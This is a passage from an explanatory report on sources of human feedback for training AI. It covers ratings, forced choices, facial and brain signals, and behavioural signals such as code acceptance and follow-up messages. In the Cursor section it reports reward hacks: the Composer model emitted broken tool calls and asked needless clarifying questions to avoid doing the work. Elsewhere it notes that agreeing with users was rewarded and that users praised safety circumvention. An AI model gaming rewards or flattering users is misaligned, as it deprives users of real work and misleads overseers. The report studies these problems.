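Some conflicts between ratings and choices arise because an attribute is hard to judge without a comparison, not because of noise. The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied how easily people can judge an attribute on its own, which is called *evaluability*, in the 1990s. In one experiment, people considered two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those who saw the new-looking one offered more. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Without a second dictionary, people could easily see that a cover was torn but had trouble judging whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

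People's preferences between language-model answers may reverse in a similar way. In one case that Bansal and colleagues examined, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull. People who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions.

Neither comparisons nor separate ratings are always closer to the target outcome. Participants in the messaging programme who see two exercises side by side might notice that one is much more specific, a difference that could well affect whether an exercise helps. They might also choose the one with the more attractive title, although in the programme each message arrives alone and nobody compares titles. A comparison should help when the important attribute is hard to judge alone, as factual accuracy often is. But if it draws attention to differences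 that nobody would notice in normal use, separate ratings are likely to be more valid.

### Inconsistent answers from the same person

All of these methods assume that people have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't, and looked for evidence in PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections of human judgements about AI. Both use scores from 0 to 100, so the results concern ratings, not choices. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

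The figure for PluriHarms is hard to interpret because it covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the other three pairs, which had equivalent meanings, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and scored a differently worded request for much the same thing 0.

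In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt and answer. The researchers sorted them by likely cause:

| Attributed cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model |
| A mistake or misunderstanding | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that merely repeated the prompt |
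| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreement with a political statement |

The large differences are real, but their causes are less certain. The researchers inferred the causes mainly from the content being rated. They took a changing score for a greeting to mean that the rater had no opinion, and usually took a changing score for a controversial answer to mean that the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. Asking raters to explain their scores, or testing whether the scores predicted their other behavior, would provide better evidence.

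In PluriHarms, more consistent people also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise is biased towards leniency. A simpler explanation for part of this could be that someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Choices can be unreliable too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Asking people to confirm a choice is therefore a poor check on it, though this doesn't prove that they would have chosen differently if asked again. In a separate test on reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels before the reward signal halved, and the usual accuracy measure hardly changed.

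### What a forced choice hides

Many comparison tasks don't let people say that two options are equally good. Wang and colleagues left out that option to make people look harder for small differences. They later discarded the 22% of pairs on which the judgements averaged to no preference, because those pairs could add noise to training. Standard Bradley–Terry training does not use ties, but an extension called the Davidson model can.

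Removing the tie option makes disagreement harder to interpret. Suppose half of all choices favour message A and half favour B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't reveal which of several very different situations has produced the split:

| Situation | Two different people disagree | The same person disagrees with an earlier choice | People say "no preference" if they can |
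|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating the question identifies the stable split, and a "no preference" option identifies indifference. If the split is stable, the programme could send different messages to A's and B's supporters, but if nobody has a preference, it may as well send whichever exercise is cheaper or better supported by research. A small sample is enough for the extra questions, as long as the same people answer the repeated ones. The repeat should come late enough that people don't just remember their first choice, because the proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent.

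Picking one winner can also hide options that most people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged whether answers to prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers and was judged by three people. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support. This may reflect the participants' general tolerance more than distinct cultural viewpoints. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if each acceptance were independent at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have at least two answers with majority support. A reward model that learns only which answer won would still score the others as worse, with no sign that most people found them acceptable.

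## Can emotional responses serve as a reward?

Ratings and choices both ask people to stop and judge something, and many people don't bother, as Kumar and colleagues found in their text-message trial. But people smile, frown and sigh without anyone asking them to, and a system that could turn those reactions into a reward would get far more feedback. Four quite different measurements go by the name of "emotional response":

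| Measurement | Raw data | How it becomes a number | How often it is available | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported mood | An answer to "How do you feel right now?" | The person picks a point on a scale | A few times a day at most | Sleep, work, habits in using the scale |
| Face or voice | Video or sound | Software measures movements or tone, and a model scores them | Many times a second, while a camera or microphone is on | Talking, chewing, politeness, other people in the room |
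| Body and brain signals | Heart rate, sweating, voltage on the scalp | Software filters out interference and measures the size of a response | Continuously, while the person wears a sensor | Movement, caffeine, surprise, effort |
| Emotion inferred from text | Messages or posts | A reader or a model assigns labels or a score | Whenever the person writes | Sarcasm, writing style, what people choose to share |

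(Tapping a heart emoji under a chatbot's answer is a deliberate click, so it has more in common with a thumbs-up.)

### Mood reports and text

A mood report is the only measure of emotion that comes from the person who has the feeling. In the messaging programme, however, mood an hour after a message is a noisy measure because it also depends on everything else that happened that day.

Asking about mood both before and after the message can reduce the noise, though it doubles the number of questions. If both reports have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the change in mood has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². That is 0.4σ² when ρ = 0.8, much less than the σ² from using the later report alone, but 1.4σ² when ρ = 0.3. Subtracting only ρ times the earlier report gives (1 − ρ²)σ², which is never worse than using the later report alone.

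Text is easy to collect from a chatbot's users, but readers often misjudge what a writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to submit their own posts and label the emotions in them, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the 729 posts. Averaged over the categories, the models found 50% of the labels that the writers chose, and 38% of the labels the models assigned matched the writers'. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found only 29% of the writers' labels, and readers from other groups found 24%.

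This test is harder than the one a reward has to pass, because a reader who mistakes joy for excitement still knows that the writer was pleased. The writers also labelled their posts up to a year after writing them, so their labels may not match what they felt at the time. Newer models may do better than these 2024 models, but no model can recover a feeling that the writer kept out of the text.

### Learning from faces

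Faces are ambiguous too, since people smile when they are satisfied, amused or frustrated. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a model to predict rewards directly from facial movements, without first identifying the emotion.

The researchers needed facial reactions paired with known rewards. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers could assume they wanted it to do well. The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, which gave participants little reason to perform for the camera.

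Software converted the video into measurements of head position and facial muscle movements. A neural network used these measurements from a short window around each event to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. The network had no information about the taxi's position or actions, so in principle it could work for other tasks.

To learn from a new person's face, the system considers all six possible rankings of the three kinds of object. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a ranking is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed reactions if that ranking is correct. The taxi then acts on the most likely ranking.

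The six researchers first tried to rank the objects themselves by watching participants' faces, while coloured masks hid what each object was. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for random guesses. Their mean score was 0.21. One scored 0.57 and another did worse than chance, so the faces contained useful information that most of them struggled to read.

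The trained network beat random guessing on held-out recordings. In a live test with ten new observers, the taxi earned more than a random policy in nine sessions, and in seven it finally favoured a ranking that led to the best behaviour. A modified version of the network also put eight recordings of a robot sorting rubbish into nearly the right order (τ = 0.70), using the averaged reactions of people who had watched it. This tested the network only on a new task, because it had already learned from the same people's faces in the taxi task.

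A random policy is a weak baseline. The observers sat in a quiet room with nothing to do but watch, whereas someone reading a self-help message on a bus might be frowning at the traffic. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would also need to infer whether a reaction is related to the machine.

### Spontaneous and exaggerated expressions

A much larger study from the same year suggests that people's faces are easier to read when they know their expressions count. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) used TAMER, a method in which a system learns to predict a trainer's feedback and chooses actions accordingly. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training a character in a Mario video game, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The researchers kept the data from 498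 visitors.

Visitors were randomly assigned to one of four conditions: they were told that their facial expressions would help train the character, shown a leaderboard comparing them with the family or friends training alongside them, given both, or given neither. In reality, only the key presses trained the character.

The researchers then trained a neural network to tell positive from negative key presses using two seconds of video around each one. They tested it on people whose videos it hadn't seen, and random guessing would have been right about half the time. If a prediction has the right sign with probability p, errors shrink the measured average difference between two actions to 2p − 1 times its true size. A learner then needs roughly 1/(2p − 1)² times as many judgements to detect a small difference, if errors are independent and equally likely in both directions.

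| Condition | Accuracy | Judgements needed, relative to key presses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66% | 9.8 |
| Told that expressions count | 70% | 6.3 |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 4.7 |
| Both | 78% | 3.2 |

The researchers then replayed the recorded sessions with predicted feedback in place of the key presses. With both the leaderboard and the instruction, the character reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it learned from the true sign of every key press. In the other conditions it did only slightly better than with random feedback.

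These results are discouraging for passive measurement. Faces were most useful when people believed that their expressions mattered and had a reason to compete. Facial tracking measured larger movements in people who had been told that their expressions counted, which Li and colleagues attribute to exaggeration. An exaggerated smile is more like a button press than an involuntary reaction. The network's task was also easier than a real system's would be, because it covered only moments when the person had just pressed a key.

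### Brain signals

Brain responses are harder to exaggerate. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage changes on the scalp, including an involuntary response when someone notices an error. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier systems often reduced this response to a yes-or-no signal and that many needed calibration for each user. In its experiments with a simulated robot arm, a reward based on the response worked better than a sparse reward, which arrives rarely, and as well as one that arrives frequently.

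*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) compared results across 12 people, using separate decoding software for each person's brain signals. For nearly all of them, adding the signals made reinforcement learning faster than using a sparse reward alone, even where the software was only moderately accurate.

Few people would wear electrodes every day, so Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, tried to predict the brain's response from images. Participants in a virtual-reality simulator drove behind a car that braked without warning. The researchers recruited 32 people but excluded 12 who got motion sickness or didn't engage enough with the task. They measured a voltage peak that appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event, and found that it was larger when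 participants had to brake themselves than when a computer braked for them.

A small neural network then learned to predict from road images whether the peak would be large or small, and was right 82% of the time. Its prediction became a penalty in the reward for a self-driving policy, on top of ordinary rewards and penalties for collisions, standing still and the gap to the next car. For comparison, three people made 2,000 choices between pairs of driving clips, which took about 10 hours, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. The driving scores, out of 100, come from five training runs per method:

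| Reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With a reward model trained on choices | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With the predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-based penalty seems to help a lot with emergency braking, but its 13-point lead over choices there could easily be luck. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, that lead has a standard error of about 22 points. The experiment also had no comparison with a network that learned to recognise a braking car without brain data, so the policy may simply have benefited from an extra warning of danger ahead.

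The peak grows with surprise and mental effort, so a large one doesn't mean that someone dislikes what happened, either. In the messaging programme, the same penalty might discourage an unexpected but useful suggestion.

### Feelings scored by a model

Some recent work uses simulated emotions as the reward. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to give emotional support by having it talk to simulated users. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays each user based on a description of a personality, a situation and a hidden goal. After each reply from the small model, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

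Training raised the small model's average score on new scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model tested. Training and testing used the same kind of simulated user, so part of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. The score was 59.6 with a more reserved simulated user that hid its goal.

The hidden goals also affect what the model learns. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they are not at fault, so a reply that agrees can raise the score whether or not it is true. (In another 66, the user wants a critical analysis of the problem, so agreement doesn't always pay.)

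Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" because the scoring model gives reasons for each change. Those reasons can't show whether a real person would feel the same way. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulated users, reports a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion scores and a questionnaire about the quality of counselling relationships. But DeepSeek-V3 produced both the emotion scores and the questionnaire answers, which it based on the simulated users' written thoughts, so the correlation shows that the model's judgements agree with each other. The main results for the trained model include no conversations with real people.

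Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, also trained with a simulated user but then tested their system on people. It helps users with tasks such as making a booking. At each turn it drafts several replies, and the simulated user reacts to each with a positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) emotion. The reward for a draft is its *emotion advantage*:

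(emotion after this draft − average over all drafts) / standard deviation over all drafts

With four drafts, it works out like this:

| Simulated user | Emotions after the four drafts | Advantage of the best draft | Advantage of each other draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to please | 0, −1, −1, −1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Easy to please | +1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Strongly affected by the reply | +1, −1, −1, −1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

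Comparing drafts removes the effect of the user's general mood from the reward, much as asking raters to choose between replies removes the effect of each rater's baseline. It also discards the size of the change, so turning a negative reaction into a positive one gets no more reward than turning it into a neutral one. The method needs simulated users because a real person can't react afresh to four replies at the same point in a conversation.

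Training on emotion alone raised the simulated users' average emotion score from 0.342 to 0.404, but the share of conversations that achieved the user's goal fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. Adding a reward for task success raised the success rate to 58.0%, with an average emotion score of 0.352. The two goals don't always conflict, since training on emotion alone slightly improved task success with a different underlying language model.

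People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk then used the system and rated how they felt on a five-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.22 for the system trained on both rewards and 4.05 for a version without emotion features or reinforcement learning, with just under 100 ratings each. Feng and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement only over an older system, which averaged 3.86. They didn't have people test the version trained on emotion alone, so the higher emotion it produced in simulation remains unconfirmed.

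### Does a reward need to identify an emotion?

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of more than 1,000 findings about facial movements and emotion. They concluded that typical studies miss how much people vary in how they convey and interpret emotions in real life, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They add in Technology Networks' *Facial Expression Analysis Tells Us Little About Emotion* that software may detect a facial movement but not its psychological meaning. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes a later study in which actors made many different faces to portray the same emotion, and similar faces didn't reliably correspond to the same emotion.

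This is a serious problem for software that labels a scowling student "angry", but a reward doesn't need that label. EMPATHIC works as long as some facial movements are more common after good outcomes than after bad ones, whatever the person is feeling.

Suppose half the messages in the programme help people, and people smile at 60% of the helpful messages and 30% of the rest. Then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 67% of smiles follow a helpful message, so a smile is useful evidence that a message helped. Now suppose the policy learns to send only jokes, 20% of which help. If people smile at 80% of the jokes whether or not they help, only 20% of smiles follow a helpful message.

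The reply to Barrett and her colleagues therefore holds only where designers have checked the link between the signal and the target outcome. If the meaning of a smile depends on the context, a link learned in one context can fail in another. Training changes the context by changing what people see. The link can also differ between people. Cui and colleagues warn that their method may work badly for groups that are rare in its training data, which is a concern because they had only 17 participants.

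### Feeling better now and being better off later

Even a perfect measure of momentary feeling could be the wrong reward. The taxi's passengers and crashes produced rewards immediately, but a self-help exercise can be unpleasant at first and useful later. Suppose one message asks people to plan a conversation they have been avoiding, and another tells them a joke. Compared with the joke, the planning message leaves people's mood 0.3 points lower after an hour but their wellbeing 0.5 points higher after six weeks. A policy trained to maximize mood after an hour would learn to send the joke.

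Measuring mood the next evening would give the discomfort time to pass, but the day's events would add noise. Designers could also use emotion as a safeguard instead of a reward. For example, the app could stop sending an exercise that often causes severe distress, without being rewarded for making people cheerful.

### Legal limits in the European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to biometric data too. A school's tutoring program therefore can't use a webcam to detect students' frustration and treat it as a negative reward. The ban doesn't stop it from asking students how they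 feel or inferring their emotions from the content of what they write, although privacy law still applies.

The Act doesn't count detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. It would be risky for a company to argue that a method like EMPATHIC is exempt because it never labels an emotion, since the method is useful only because facial movements indicate whether someone is pleased. Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but requires organisations that use it to tell the people exposed to it.

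## What do behavioural signals measure?

A behavioural signal records something people do, so nobody has to fill in a rating or sit in front of a camera. In the messaging programme, the app could record whether a participant opened a message, did the exercise, came back the next day, and was still taking part in week six. The main difference between these signals is how far each one is from the message that may have caused it. For a chatbot or coding assistant, the order from nearest to furthest looks roughly like this:

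| Signal | When it arrives | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting, editing or deleting an output | Seconds to hours | Haste, trust in the tool, the length of the output |
| The user's next message | Minutes | Whether the user bothers to comment |
| Session length | End of the session | Free time, difficulty of the task, failed attempts |
| Return the next day | One day | Weekends, deadlines, habit |
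| Retention (whether the user is still active after a set period) | Weeks or months | Price, rival products, an employer's choice of tools |
| A real-world result, such as a test score | Weeks or months | Teachers, colleagues, earlier ability |

Some signals can be collected before the user has finished reading. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. Adding these signals to a text-based reward model raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%.

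Near signals are plentiful and easy to link to one action. Suppose each user of a chatbot asks one question a month that the old version answers badly and a new version answers well. Users accept 40% of the old answers to this question and 60% of the new ones. The better answer also raises the share of users who are still active at the end of the month from 80% to 80.2%. An experiment that measures acceptance needs about 95 of these answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. An experiment that measures retention needs about 626,000 users per version, because everything else that happens during the month affects retention too. But retention is closer to what the designers care about, since people accept many answers that turn out to be useless.

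Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) ran into this limit in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, which used 3.1 million messages from Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. They could train effective models to predict several features of the user's next message, such as its length, but not how many more messages or words the user would write in the rest of the conversation.

### Accepting and keeping an output

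Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on the nearest signal in the table. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

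0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. (The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.) The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted interruptions.

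Acceptance rate alone can favour trivial suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this problem with its Copilot coding assistant. The company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. Suppose programmers accept half of all 10-character suggestions and a quarter of all 200-character ones. The short suggestions have the higher acceptance rate but yield an average of 5 accepted characters per suggestion shown, compared with 50 for the long ones. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. But rewarding length also has problems. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions with too many comments, so the team added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

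Acceptance also depends on who receives the code. Cursor reports that junior developers accept more of Tab's suggestions than senior developers do, while senior developers accept more code from its agent, which carries out whole tasks. Acceptance of the agent's code rises by about 6% with each standard deviation of experience. As with strict and generous raters, a version of the agent that happens to reach more senior developers will look better than it is.

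### Cursor's live training

Cursor's agent model, Composer, edits files and runs commands, so one keypress can't show whether it did a good job. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures Cursor uses to test changes to the software around its models. One is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed code that remains in the user's project after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's reply. Moving on to the next feature is a good sign, and pasting in an error report is a bad one.

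In 2026 Cursor began using reactions from live users to train Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, the new version goes live and the next cycle uses reactions to it.

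The short cycle keeps the training data close to what the current model does. Training on older data is more likely to keep reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits persisting in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a persistence rate of 80% would rise to 81.8%, and a dissatisfied follow-up rate of 10% would fall to 9.7%. The published results include no sample sizes or margins of error. The persistence and follow-up measures both seem very similar to the reward used in training. Their improvement suggests that training achieved its aim, but it doesn't show that users' software was any better a month later. Faster responses may also explain some of the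 drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

Training also produced two reward hacks. The first involved *tool calls*, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a hard task has a 30% chance of success. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call carries no penalty. Training made genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and broken calls became more common because they were never penalised. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. With the numbers above, a broken call would now receive −1, which is worse than the −0.4 expected from a genuine attempt.

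The second hack was asking needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the exact change.

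In both cases, the model could avoid a negative reward by not doing the work. A reward of zero for doing nothing suits Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. It suits Composer less well, because the user is still waiting for the change they asked for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get things done and complain when they can't. That seems right for failures that users notice quickly. But someone who keeps bad code without reading it produces the same signal as someone who checked good code and approved it. The team also expects agents to work for hours before returning to the user. Feedback will then be less frequent but more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result.

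### Reading feedback from the next message

Chatbot users often reveal what they thought of an answer in what they type next. Three analyses of WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, give very different estimates of how often this happens:

| Analysis | What counts as feedback | Share of follow-up messages |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* | Praise, corrections, rephrased requests, requests for missing information | 88% of second messages, 99% from the fifth onwards |
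| Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | Praise, or a new attempt at the request with added detail or criticism | 38% |
| Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD* | Only explicit approval or disapproval | 18% |

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. A message such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is feedback if it means the first plot was incomplete, but it contains no explicit criticism. Liu and colleagues also labelled only 34 WildChat conversations, many of them long, and feedback is more common late in a conversation, partly because people satisfied with the first answer have already left. All three analyses found that praise is rare. In Peng and colleagues' sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 17% were negative and 1% positive.

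A system that learns from these messages needs a model to find the feedback. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on conversations that people had labelled in full. With the better of two prompts, it found 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained some. For every 100 messages with feedback, it would miss 64 and add 23 false alarms. People did better, with two researchers who labelled the same conversations reaching a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70.

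Peng and colleagues had more success with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When they checked 200 of its classifications by hand, most of the positive and negative labels were right. Their narrower definition probably also made the task easier.

### Unjustified complaints and unwelcome praise

Even a correctly detected complaint can be a bad reason to change the model, because users may object when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases among the complaints and corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of their final dataset of about 186,000 examples. The corrections raised the share of harmful requests for which their reward model preferred a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%.

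The correction also made the reward model worse on harmless requests, where its preference for a helpful answer over a refusal fell from 97% to 72%. The 572 labels may have had such a large effect because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found that they made up less than 1% of WildChat responses, so these labels could be a large part of what the reward model learned about refusals.

Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for going along with attempts to get around its safety rules in the logs of LMSYS, a website where people compare chatbots. Some users did this to encourage further harmful answers. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections of logs, so training a model to repeat responses that users praised would reinforce some of the behaviour its designers most want to prevent.

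### Does training on follow-up messages help?

Liu and colleagues got mixed results. Simply promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones left one small model, Vicuna-7B, about the same on short questions and worse on long ones. They then tried using what the complaints said. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to WildChat requests, and the researchers trained Vicuna-7B on them:

| Training data | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Longer, harder questions (WildBench) |
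|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers revised in light of the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints helped on short questions and hurt on long ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that the long questions are already clear. Training a model to guess at unspoken wishes could make it follow clear instructions less closely.

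Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the language models used to judge tests of user feedback can miss the improvements it brings. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them, with or without feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. A judge model then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback fixed the error. It chose the corrected revision 81% of the time when the small model had written the revisions, but only 55% of the time when the large model had.

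With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are less reliable because the automatic success check agreed only weakly with human checks on real complaints (0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The experiment tested whether feedback helps a model revise one answer, which is easier than learning something that improves later answers.

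*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains models on users' follow-up messages without classifying them. The method compares the probability of each word in the original answer with its probability when the user's reply is added to the model's input. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.3 to 0.03, the word's training signal is ln(0.03/0.3) = −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. After training on 14,000 conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of instruction-following and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a knowledge test. A smaller model gained 8 points on a test scored by a language model but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts.

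The reward model from Peng and colleagues produced larger gains. When they used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a reward model trained on conventional preference data. Part of the advantage was on maths problems with definite answers, so a judge's tastes can't explain all of it. They also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced a better reward model.

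These results suggest that follow-up messages are useful after careful filtering, and Jin and colleagues also found filtering essential. Filtering is needed partly because much of the feedback is personal. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that everyone wants vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and the model classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

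One message can contain several kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split messages into parts before training. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy trains a separate component that learns when such extras are appropriate, and an unrelated request for a poem doesn't change the model.

### When the same act has opposite meanings

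Follow-up questions show how hard behaviour can be to interpret. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as a sign of interest and give the previous answer a good score. Liu and colleagues use a scheme that counts a request for missing information as negative feedback. Both can be right, since users may ask a question out of curiosity or because the answer left something out.

Session length is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose chatbot A solves 80% of users' problems and chatbot B solves 60%. A session lasts 3 minutes if the chatbot solves the problem and 10 minutes if it doesn't, because the user keeps trying. The average session lasts 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 minutes with A and 5.8 minutes with B, so rewarding long sessions would favour the worse chatbot. In a storytelling app, though, longer sessions could well mean better stories.

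Pang and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot selects its messages by such signals. For each message, BlenderBot generated 20 candidates, and a model picked the one most likely to produce the desired response. Crowdworkers compared the results with the chatbot's normal messages, and a language model labelled undesirable behaviour:

| Desired response | Wins minus losses against normal messages | Controversial | Unfriendly |
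|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal messages) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Selecting for any reply made messages more controversial but no better liked, possibly because provocative messages tend to get replies. The last message of every conversation also counts as a failure under this signal, even if it solved the user's problem. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages, although Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could also mean avoiding serious subjects.

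A second observation can often show which of the two meanings applies. If users keep rephrasing the same request, a long session probably reflects failure, whereas new requests suggest that the earlier answers were good enough. Return visits are ambiguous too. A participant in the messaging programme who stops opening the app may have lost interest, or may have learned the exercises and no longer need reminders. Asking a small random sample of those who left would show which is more common.

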